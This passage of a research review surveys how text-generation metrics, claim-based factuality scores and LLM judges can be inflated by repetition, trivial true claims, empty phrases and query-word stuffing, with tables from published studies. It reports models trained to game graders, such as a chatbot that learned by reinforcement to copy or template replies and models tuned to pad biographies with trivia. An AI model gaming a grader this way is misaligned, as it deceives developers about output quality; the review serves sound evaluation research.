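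He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested how such scores respond to repetition. They took good human-written texts (1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, 100 news summaries and 1,000 translations from German) and added 10, 20 or 30 copies of each text's last four tokens, counting punctuation. One Wikipedia paragraph, for example, ended by repeating "dissensions that occur." A metric failed if the repetitive texts scored at least as well as the originals on average.

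| Score and type of text | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity, Wikipedia (lower is better) | 21.81 | 15.48 | 10.70 | 8.08 |
| RoBERTa perplexity, Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.635 | 2.241 | 2.019 | 1.867 |
| BARTScore precision, summaries | −2.718 | −2.122 | −1.675 | −1.451 |
| BARTScore recall, summaries | −3.249 | −3.246 | −3.251 | −3.252 |
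| BARTScore average, translations | −1.868 | −1.956 | −1.864 | −1.839 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The repetitive text did better on the first two scores at every level. GPT-2's perplexity fell by almost two thirds, and the averaging explains nearly all of the drop. The paragraphs were about 256 tokens long, and thirty copies add 120 tokens. If those were completely predictable, a perplexity of 21.8 would fall to about 8.2, close to the 8.08 that He and colleagues measured. A developer who chose generation settings by the lowest perplexity would therefore tend to choose settings that produce repetitive text.

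Unlike a left-to-right model, RoBERTa hides each token in turn and predicts it from the text on both sides. It is still vulnerable to repetition, presumably because the neighbouring copies reveal the hidden word.

On summaries, the gain in BARTScore came from precision, where the geometric mean probability per token rose from 6.6% to 23.4%. Recall hardly changed, which follows from the definitions. Precision is computed over the answer's tokens, including all the copies, while recall is computed over the reference's tokens, whose number is fixed.

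The translation rows show a different pattern. The BARTScore version in the table, which had extra training on paraphrases, correctly scored ten copies lower than the original. With twenty copies the score was back to about the original level, and with thirty it was higher. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, also recovered after an initial drop, but never returned to its original score. This is probably because the first copy is improbable, whereas later copies are almost certain, so the average falls at first and then climbs. A test with only a few repeats can therefore give a misleadingly good result, which may be why BARTScore looked much safer in the *DEMETR* test, which used three surplus words.

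He and colleagues also tested BERTScore, and they don't list it as failing on repetition. BLEU passed all of their translation tests. They note that BLEU still agrees less well with human judgments than metrics built on language models do, so passing these tests doesn't make it the better metric overall.

Averaging also causes the failure in another test by He and colleagues, in which a summarizer returns the whole article. BARTScore's source-based version scored the copied article higher than a human-written summary (−0.368 against −1.376). Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them reversed the order (−166.25 against −82.95). Under a sum, no extra token can raise the score, because a log-probability is never above zero. But a sum favours summaries that are too short, so it would need something like BLEU's brevity penalty. For repetition, He and colleagues point to the common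 practice of reporting a separate measure of how often phrases recur.

He and colleagues also built 256-token texts by joining common four-word phrases, such as "in the middle of", at random. Real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6, compared with 4.5 for strings of the ten most common phrases and 18.2 for strings drawn from the hundred most common. They attribute the random strings' lower perplexity to the model's reliance on nearby words. Repetition probably contributed, since a text with room for 64 phrases uses each of ten phrases about six times on average. Random phrases did not score better than real text on translations or summaries, where the score also depends on a source or reference that the phrases don't fit.

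### Why repeated text becomes more probable

A language model predicts each token from the text before it. If a phrase has already occurred, the earlier copy shows how it continues, and the model gives that continuation a higher probability. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-2 gave the first repeat of "hard to miss." a slightly higher probability than the original, and each later copy a higher probability still.

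*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measures the effect on a sentence *s* of *L* tokens. At its *N*th occurrence in a row, the average probability of its tokens is

$$\text{TP}_N = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} P(w_i \mid N-1 \text{ earlier copies of } s,\ w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

This almost always rises as *N* grows. It was significantly higher after ten repeats in every model tested, and a single repeated token was enough to start the increase.

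*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that sentences that were already probable gain the most probability when repeated, so a fluent stock phrase should do better than gibberish. Models probably didn't learn this pattern from people repeating whole sentences, since the paper found a sentence repetition rate of only 0.01% in human-written Wikipedia text. They more plausibly learned it from names and short phrases, which recur in ordinary text and make copying from earlier text a good guess.

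Self-reinforcement also helps explain why models get stuck in loops like those Pipis and colleagues counted. According to *Penalty Decoding* (2023), the reinforced tokens crowd out the alternatives until the model can hardly generate anything else. A likelihood grader built on a similar model will then assign the loop a high probability, so it is weakest at detecting a fault that such models tend to produce.

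### Newer translation metrics

Translation researchers have since moved towards metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX, which are large models trained on human ratings of translation errors. According to *Remedy-R* (2025), their training also included artificial examples of empty and invented translations. This should help them catch those faults, but not every other kind. In the paper's tests, MetricX-24 and an older version of COMET sometimes gave high scores to nonsense or to untranslated copies of the source text.

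*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared eight metrics by keeping the translation fixed and corrupting the reference. A metric should score the translation lower when the reference is wrong, but MetricX and xCOMET scored it higher in 7% and 8% of cases on average, and BERTScore did so in 15%. Almost all of BERTScore's failures came from one corruption, replacing names in the reference with other names. When the reference was in the wrong language, BERTScore almost never failed, while the newer metrics failed 12% to 14% of the time.

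None of the seven corruptions was repetition, so the results don't establish how xCOMET or MetricX would score Answer C. One corruption is relevant to padding because it added a neighbouring sentence to the reference. BERTScore fell in nearly every case, by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.066 when the neighbouring sentence replaced the whole reference. BERTScore's F1 is the same when the answer and the reference are swapped, so the result for the added sentence should also apply to a padded answer.

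Metrics that use no reference may penalize repetition only because it adds length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that these metrics score longer translations lower than shorter ones of equal quality, and that the gap grows with length. Such a metric would therefore take points from a long, accurate translation as well as from a looping one.

Repetition is still common enough to need measuring. *VideoSTF* (2026) tested models that write descriptions of videos. Severely repetitive descriptions used about 2.6 times as many tokens as others without adding information, and the number of distinct content words per hundred fell from 46.1 to 16.9. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the videos couldn't reveal this, because an answer that is a single option is too short to repeat itself.

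## Repeated and trivial claims against factual precision

Claim checkers score an answer by whether its statements are true. Answer B is a bare list of keywords, so it has no statements to score. Answer C scores much higher because "yeast ferments sugar" is true all four times it appears.

### Splitting an answer and verifying the pieces

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the best-known version of the method. First, a language model splits the answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The grader then looks up passages in a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and a model labels each fact true or false. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their tests mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of an answer is its factual precision:

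$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

A model's FActScore is the average over its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3% and those by PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. With the best variant of the automatic method for each model, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one.

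The automatic version lacks one protection against padding that human annotation had. Annotators could label a fact irrelevant, and the published scores count irrelevant facts as failures. PerplexityAI had many of them because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The automatic version labels facts only as true or false, so an off-topic fact passes if the source supports it.

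SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses the same prompt to split answers into claims, but verifies the claims against search results and also checks them for relevance.

### One safe fact, ten times

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* (unrelated to the similarly named video-search paper) that a writer can easily exploit this formula. A biography of Joe Biden that consists of "Biden is a human." repeated ten times has a factual precision of 10/10. The splitter usually extracts claims from each sentence separately and then joins the lists, so it never compares the tenth sentence with the first. Factual precision has no equivalent of clipping, because there is no reference answer to limit how many times a claim can earn credit.

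In the bread example, Answer A makes about three claims (yeast eats sugar, it gives off carbon dioxide, the gas puffs up the dough) and scores 3/3. Answer C scores 4/4. If A also included a fourth claim that was wrong, its score would fall to 3/4, below C's.

Suppose *s* of an answer's *n* claims have support, and the writer adds one more that has probability *p* of being supported. The expected score becomes (*s* + *p*)/(*n* + 1), which is an improvement whenever

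$$p > \frac{s}{n}$$

A new claim therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. Repeating a fact known to be true always does so unless the score is already perfect, but adding new information often doesn't. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were significantly less accurate than early ones, so a model that keeps adding detail tends to lower its score.

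### Models tuned to write trivia

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models could learn to exploit this. They wrote a few example biographies in each of two styles, trivial and repetitive, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce many more. The trivial style had sentences like "Adil Rami can move" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style restated one easy fact, such as a person's nationality, up to twenty times in different words. It was also meant to list alternatives where a fact was uncertain. They then tuned copies of Mistral and of GPT-2, a much weaker model, on each style.

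In response, they built a filter called CORE. The table gives Mistral's factual precision, and its first two pairs of rows are for biographies of people.

| Grader and subject | Normal text | Trivial text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| the same with CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| SAFE, biographies | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| the same with CORE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
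| SAFE, medical questions | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| the same with CORE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Trivial text raised Mistral's FActScore on biographies by 29 points. It also raised scores under SAFE, whose relevance check did little to prevent this. The gains were small on medical questions, where normal answers already scored over 80%. GPT-2 scored 82.2% on biographies with trivial text, well above Mistral's normal 54.0%, but only 35.4% with repetition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model needs to know a true fact about a person before it can repeat it, but can write that the person exists without knowing anything about them.

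In a second experiment, they used padding to hide errors. They extracted the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify each with a probability of one half, and merged the results into a readable text. They then appended trivial or repetitive sentences from the tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones on FActScore, but with CORE they never did.

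Trivial true claims can offset false ones in a factual precision score. If six of a biography's ten claims are true, it scores 60%. Falsifying three of the six lowers the score to 30%, but adding eight trivial truths raises it to 11/18, or 61%, even though the three new errors remain.

### How CORE selects claims

CORE sits between splitting and verification and passes on only some of the claims. It gives each claim *i* a weight *w* for informativeness and a variable *x*, which is 1 if the claim is kept and 0 if not. It then solves

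$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Adil Rami is a French footballer" entails "Adil Rami plays football", so CORE can keep only one of the two. CORE also requires a set share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because the tools that split an answer into claims sometimes distort what it says.

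The weights come from a list of "bleached" claims, which are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, the list includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X exists". A model estimates the probability *P* of a claim given each bleached claim, and the claim's weight is the lowest resulting value of −log *P*. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.9 weighs 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.01 weighs 4.6. CORE drops any claim that a bleached claim entails.

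The weights also stop a writer from hedging by listing every possibility. Suppose an answer about a coin toss yields three claims, "the coin lands heads and tails", "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". The first entails each of the others, so CORE can keep either the first or the other two. With equal weights it would keep the last two, one of which is true, and the answer would score 50%. Under the informativeness weights, the last two claims weigh 0.69 each, or 1.39 together. The first claim is nearly impossible. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, it weighs 4.6, so CORE keeps only that claim and the answer scores 0.

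This result depends on the splitter producing the combined claim. If the splitter lists only "heads" and "tails", neither entails the other, and CORE's rule doesn't cover contradiction, so CORE keeps both and the score is 50% again.

CORE also leaves Answer C with a perfect score, because it reduces the four copies to one true claim. Removing duplicates takes away the gain from repetition but doesn't penalize an answer for containing little else, since precision doesn't measure coverage. The repetitive biographies probably fell as far as 21.9% for other reasons. Twenty ways of stating a nationality tend to become separate claims, since a person can hold Indian nationality without being of Indian descent. When one version does entail another, CORE favours the more specific one, which is more likely to be wrong.

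The method's accuracy depends on the models that judge entailment and estimate probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They tried three different entailment models and got almost the same scores, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but they tested this on normal biographies, not on text written to fool the grader. They had no human scores for the manipulated texts and judged CORE by whether it ranked them below normal ones. They don't claim that CORE prevents every way of inflating a score.

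### Why counting claims doesn't measure coverage

Precision alone favours short answers as well as repetitive ones. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the rate of refusals alongside the score. Their software also has a length penalty. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the penalty applies by default only to answers with fewer than ten facts, or about two sentences, so ten copies of "Biden is a human." would avoid it.

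SAFE adds a recall term, which *VERISCORE* (2024) adopted for its own claim checker. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in the answer and *K* a target number of them:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

The F1 of factual precision and this recall is called F1@K. Here is how three answers score if *K* is 30:

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with five errors | 20 | 25 | 0.73 |
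| The same, plus ten copies of one true claim | 30 | 35 | 0.92 |
| One true claim, thirty times | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |

Each copy of a claim now raises recall as well as precision until the count reaches *K*. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that only a response that is both highly factual and sufficiently detailed can achieve a high F1@K. The third answer is a counterexample, unless the splitter removes duplicates.

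*VERISCORE* sets *K*, the target number of facts, to the median number extracted from all the models' responses in a domain, so if most models pad their answers, the target rises for all of them. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle because the number of facts an answer needs depends on the question and the level of detail requested.

They instead extract facts from retrieved documents and measure how many the answer covers. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher, at 44.4% against 42.6%, and its precision was ten points lower, at 28.6%. On biographies, Llama 3.1 8B made more claims than GPT-4o-mini but covered a smaller share of the reference facts, 5.0% against 9.1%. All these percentages depend heavily on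 what the search retrieved, so the comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute levels.

Repeating a fact doesn't raise this kind of recall, because each fact on the list counts only once. Padding an answer with true claims can still raise F1, because it improves precision without changing recall.

Training can reward such padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for factual precision gained 24.7 points of precision and included more supported facts. Yet its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's answers, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. In another version, the win rate fell to 36.9%, and the researchers found that general true statements inflated both precision and the number of facts. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain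 in precision.

However, a relevance reward helps only if it is strong enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined the reward used in FactGRPO, a training method that also combines factuality with relevance. The factuality term dominated, so a model could still raise its reward with true but off-topic claims.

### Weighting claims by importance

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists as one of the method's three assumptions. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an answer gets the most important claim wrong. In one of their examples, the question is how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that says nine can still score well, because the wrong number is one claim among many correct ones about the planets.

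They collected 6,733 questions from six datasets and had GPT-4o write an answer to each. GPT-4o then made two altered copies, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. Their own measures, called VITAL, use a model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, without regard to whether it is true. They then score only the vital ones. These are the results for questions with a single correct answer:

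| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore almost unchanged, and falsifying it lowered the score by only six points. Precision on vital claims fell by 24 points when the answer was falsified, but only recall could detect a missing answer. The advantage of precision on vital claims over FActScore was much smaller on open-ended prompts such as requests for a biography, probably because it is unclear which facts about a person's life are vital. Falsifying a key fact in those responses lowered FActScore by 4.8 points and precision on vital claims by 7.3.

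Wanner and colleagues didn't test padding or repetition, but their definitions suggest how the measures would respond. Trivial claims should have no effect on precision if the model labels them less important, as it did with "X is a song" in one example. Repeating a vital claim could still raise the score, because the formula doesn't remove duplicates. The last measure in the table is the most robust of the four to padding and repetition, since one unsupported vital claim flags an answer however many true claims it contains. But it also flagged 45% of the unaltered answers, so it would be a strict pass mark.

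Jafari and colleagues apply importance to recall instead. A model gives each reference fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for how central it is to the topic. The fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two rescaled ratings, and recall is the share of total importance that the answer covers. An answer therefore gains little by covering peripheral facts, but this measure, like any form of recall, does not penalize surplus text.

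### Phrases with no content

Text that makes no claim about the subject can change some automatic factuality scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) studied six graders that score how consistent a summary is with its source document. These were GPT-4o-mini with a prompt; QuestEval, which generates and answers questions; SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment model; and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models built or trained for evaluation.

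To find phrases that might raise scores, the researchers took the top fifth of summaries under each grader and looked for word pairs that were especially characteristic of them. They combined two of these pairs, "the document" and "document discusses", into the phrase "the document discusses". A second phrase asserted that the summary agreed with the document. They tested each phrase first in place of the summary, then at the end of it.

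On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the bare phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries they replaced. Adding a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory". Appending "The document discusses." raised the score to 0.49, and the phrase alone scored 0.98.

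Such phrases are unlike anything in the graders' training data, but Ramprasad and Wallace defend the test because people use these graders on arbitrary summaries. The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, but it had a different weakness. When the source document contradicted well-known facts, it rated a true summary that the document didn't support above one that it did in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate.

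These figures cover only the six graders tested and may not hold for later checkers. *VERISCORE*, which wasn't among the six, extracts only verifiable claims, so its design suggests that it would discard a fragment like "the document discusses". The VITAL measures came later, and Wanner and colleagues tested them on missing and false facts, not on empty phrases.

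## Keyword stuffing against learned graders and LLM judges

A person can see at once that Answer B, the bare list of keywords, explains nothing about bread. Some graders trained on large amounts of text can detect this too, but researchers have found others that score meaningless or irrelevant text above real answers. LLM judges differ widely in how often they make this mistake.

Ding and Riordan (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, found that systems trained to score the content of students' short answers were surprisingly vulnerable to answers written to exploit them. Adding such answers to the training data helped considerably but did not solve the problem. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) reports that graders that compare answers as vectors are especially prone to errors on certain kinds of response, which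 examinees can exploit to get undeserved credit.

### Training a chatbot against a metric

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) had a chatbot find weaknesses in trained metrics by trial and error. These metrics read a conversation and a proposed reply, then score the reply without a reference answer. Developers had reason to trust the scores because they correlated with human ratings.

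The search used reinforcement learning. The chatbot, Blenderbot, read a conversation *c* from a dataset and wrote a reply *r*, and the metric's score for that reply became the reward. Each update then moved the chatbot's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid c)\cdot A(c,r)$$

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives this reply, and the advantage *A* is the reply's score minus the expected score. Training made replies that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Deriu and colleagues ran 7,500 updates for each metric and dataset, repeated the process ten times, and kept the run with the highest score.

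The chatbot settled on one of three habits rather than becoming better at conversation, which suggests that the metrics did not measure quality. It copied parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I"; gave the same reply to everything, such as a pair of questions about the other person's job and hobbies; or filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. Deriu and colleagues also scored a plain copy of the conversation. The table gives the results for DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations.

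| Metric | Human reply | Plain copy | Reply found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval version | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| USR, likelihood version | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 |
| USR, the two combined | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| Blender likelihood | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 |

Across all three datasets, the plain copy outscored the human reply in 12 of 18 comparisons. ATT was the only metric that always scored copies below human replies, but on DailyDialog it gave its highest score to a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and mild swearing, about 700 times the score of the human replies.

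On the combined USR metric, the template the search found for the chatbot scored below the human replies, but plain copying scored well above them. The search missed a simple strategy that worked much better than the one it found, so a failed search is weak evidence that a grader is sound. Combining the two versions of USR did not protect against copying, because each version already favoured it.

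### Query words in irrelevant passages

LLM judges are much larger than these metrics and can follow written instructions. Search engine developers use them to label how relevant a passage is to a query, which saves paying people to read thousands of passages. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges: a smaller and a larger model from each of Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, and three GPT models from OpenAI. Each judge gave a label from 0 (the passage is unrelated to the query) to 3 (the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer).

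On ordinary passages, the better judges agreed with human assessors about as well as people agree with one another, but they tended to err by accepting irrelevant passages. People called 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with a basic prompt called 53% relevant. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected.

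That difference could have had other causes, so Alaofi and colleagues built passages in which nothing except the query words could suggest relevance. Half of their tests used 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, which produced nonsense. The others used real passages that both a human assessor and the judge under test had labelled 0. They inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words separately. The correct label was still 0 in every case, so the mean absolute error is simply the average label:

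$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - 0| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

They ran the tests with three prompts. In the basic prompt, they gave the judge the scale and asked for a number. In the second, they asked for an explanation before the label. In the third, they asked the judge to consider the searcher's intent and how useful the passage would be for a report.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of the random passages "perfectly relevant". Those labels alone contribute 0.26 × 3 = 0.78 to its error. The other two prompts reduced the problem. Inserting the whole query misled GPT-4 more often than scattering the query's words did, at least in random text.

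Real passages raised the error of all nine judges more than random words did. GPT-4 usually gave them a 1, which means a passage seems related but doesn't answer the query. This is a smaller mistake, and perhaps a debatable one, since the passage now mentions the topic. GPT-4o was the most robust overall, particularly on random words.

Alaofi and colleagues lengthened the random passages to 200 and 400 words but still inserted the query only once. Most judges showed no consistent change, but GPT-4 made more errors as the passages grew.

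A judge's agreement with people on ordinary passages only partly predicted its errors on these tests. Agreement accounted for about 46% of the variation in error (correlation −0.678). The basic prompt agreed well with people but did badly on stuffed text.

### Newer relevance judges

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of matching words from the effect of an actual answer. They tested four small open-weight models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B) on passages that both people and the model had rejected, adding one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using "goldfish" or "grow". Another mentioned both words as an example of "word grouping in text data". The third was just the query.

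Most of the models gave passages containing the real answer a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. These labels are partly fair, because the rest of the passage was irrelevant. But Gemma labelled most of the passages containing only the query "perfectly relevant", so it rated a repeated question above a reworded answer. Word overlap makes the same mistake with Answers A and B. Gemma also gave the meaningless "word grouping" sentence labels comparable to those for the real answer. Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant to the repeated query, and Qwen mostly gave the "word grouping" sentence a 0.

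A developer can't easily filter out such errors by model confidence. When labeling ordinary passages as either relevant or non-relevant, the models gave their chosen label an average probability above 95%, whether it was right or wrong.

In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two larger open-weight models by inserting the query phrase in eight languages and measuring how often the judge called a passage relevant when people had not.

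| Judge | No insertion | Query in English | Range over all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 25% to 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 30% to 38% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower starting rates, 19% and 23%, which would make the increases larger. The phrase harmed GPT-OSS's judgments more in Vietnamese, Thai, Russian and Arabic than in English. Identical spelling can't explain this, so the judges must have responded at least partly to the phrase's meaning. A judge that understands more languages therefore has more ways to recognize a repeated query, and a program that searches for the query's exact words would miss the translations.

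Newer judges are not clearly harder to fool than older ones. GPT-4o, from May 2024, resisted random words well, while Gemma 3, which is newer but much smaller, gave top marks for a repeated query. Score increases were moderate for GPT-OSS and Qwen3-32B. The studies used different passages and measures, so their figures can't be used to rank the models. Neither 2026 study tested the strongest proprietary models of that year.

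### Padding and repetition in front of an LLM judge

Yu and colleagues also had another model lengthen or shorten passages while preserving their meaning. All four judges gave the shortened versions lower labels. Lengthening raised the labels of passages that had started low but sometimes lowered the labels of highly relevant passages.

The effect of padding depends on the judge's model family. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was missing real content, however, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o were not just marking down length. Subtracting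 points for length could help with Gemini or Llama but make Claude's preference for short answers too strong.

Repetition has had less testing. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, took good answers in four languages, added repetition, and had a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model choose the better version. The judge chose the repetitive version in 7.5% of English comparisons, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each language had only 40 comparisons, so the English and Hindi figures amount to 3 and 10 choices. By the formula printed in the paper, each repetitive answer had just one extra sentence. Scores on some likelihood metrics fall after a few repeats and recover after twenty or thirty, so this test can't establish how the judge would treat a long loop.

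KC combines each judge's measurements into a reliability score, which deducts points for preferring the repetitive version only if the judge does so more than half the time. Hindi therefore got the highest reliability score of the four languages, even though judges chose the repetitive version most often in that language.

### Long, vague and contradictory answers against a reference

The best evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026), which studied judges that only have to decide whether a response matches a reference answer. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B wrote free-text answers to more than 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and about 200 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both tests are normally multiple-choice.

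Each model wrote four responses to every question. The baseline prompt asked for a concise answer of three or four sentences. The second asked for 10 to 15 sentences. The third instructed the model to stay vague and, if unsure, to include several possible answers. The fourth supplied the multiple-choice options and asked for a contradictory response, with the best option near the beginning and the worst near the end. Four models then graded the responses, once as right or wrong and once on a scale from 0 to 1.

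The baseline had a higher average score than the manipulated responses in nearly every comparison, though Khatore and colleagues had expected the opposite. Long answers often scored lower than concise ones, and so did the contradictory answers. Containment would have passed any contradictory response that quoted the correct option, so an LLM with a reference was a clear improvement on those responses.

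The exception they name is Gemma-2-2B, the smallest grader. On some sets of questions it marked every response correct, so its errors were not specific to manipulated text.

Their detailed results for vague answers on GPQA are less uniform than that summary. They report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. A positive value means the vague answers scored higher. Each cell below covers four graders and two kinds of question.

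| Model writing the answers | Vague answers ahead, right-or-wrong grading | Vague answers ahead, 0-to-1 grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The gains were small. The largest was 0.30, from Gemma-2-2B, and most of the others were under 0.15. With about a hundred questions in each set, differences of that size could easily be chance, and the graders were all marking the same responses. But there is also a simple reason to expect the pattern. Suppose a writer who commits to one answer is right with probability *q*, and a vague answer earns partial credit *h*. Being vague then pays on average whenever

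$$h > q$$

A strict right-or-wrong grader makes *h* zero, so vagueness never helps. On a 0-to-1 scale, it can help a writer who is often wrong, as Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker of the two models, presumably was. The student with four equally likely capitals has a *q* of 0.25, so a list is the better choice if it earns more than 0.25 in partial credit.

The manipulations may also have changed whether the responses were correct. Khatore and colleagues describe the long answers as having extra length without a change in content, but the models wrote them from scratch instead of padding the baseline. The vague prompt also told the model that it did not need to be accurate. One question asks how the wavelengths of a lithium ion's spectrum compare with hydrogen's. The baseline gives one ninth, while the vague version says only that they are often shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic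 number, so marking it down is correct. The experiment is good evidence that these judges don't reward vagueness, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding surplus text to an otherwise unchanged answer.

### What could explain the difference

A reference answer probably helps a judge resist keyword stuffing. It lets the judge look for the answer itself, whereas a judge with only the query has nothing else to compare a passage with, and a copy of the query matches it perfectly. None of these studies tested this directly by giving a judge the same stuffed text with and without a reference. Khatore and colleagues found that judges with a reference were stricter overall than judges without one, but their comparison did not measure resistance to manipulation.

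*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges credited answers with almost no content even when the prompt included the correct answer, so a reference answer isn't sufficient protection on its own. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of wrongly accepted answers from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of more general reasoning questions. Many answers to those general questions also make no sense without the question. This remedy isn't available for relevance judging, because the judge needs the query.

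Researchers have compared binary and graded scales, but the results are hard to interpret. In the study by Khatore and colleagues, vague answers raised the grade of 0% to 9% of GPQA responses under right-or-wrong grading and 13% to 49% under the finer scale. Much of that gap arises because any increase counts on the finer scale, even one of 0.1. These figures also leave out how many responses lost points. Yu and colleagues found that their judges rated 19% to 45% of ordinary passages too highly with two labels and 45% to 67% with four. When they converted the four labels to two afterwards, overrating fell below the rate they got by asking for two labels directly. The higher rate with four labels may therefore come more from the extra room for small errors than from the graded scale itself. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the keyword tests with two labels.

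Relevance is also a looser standard than correctness. A passage about fish tanks that contains the words "do goldfish grow" is arguably related to the query, though it doesn't answer it. This could account for many of the 1s, but not for top marks given to random words. Experiments by Alaofi and colleagues show that the wording of a relevance prompt matters. No one in these studies had the same judge grade the same stuffed text for both relevance and correctness.

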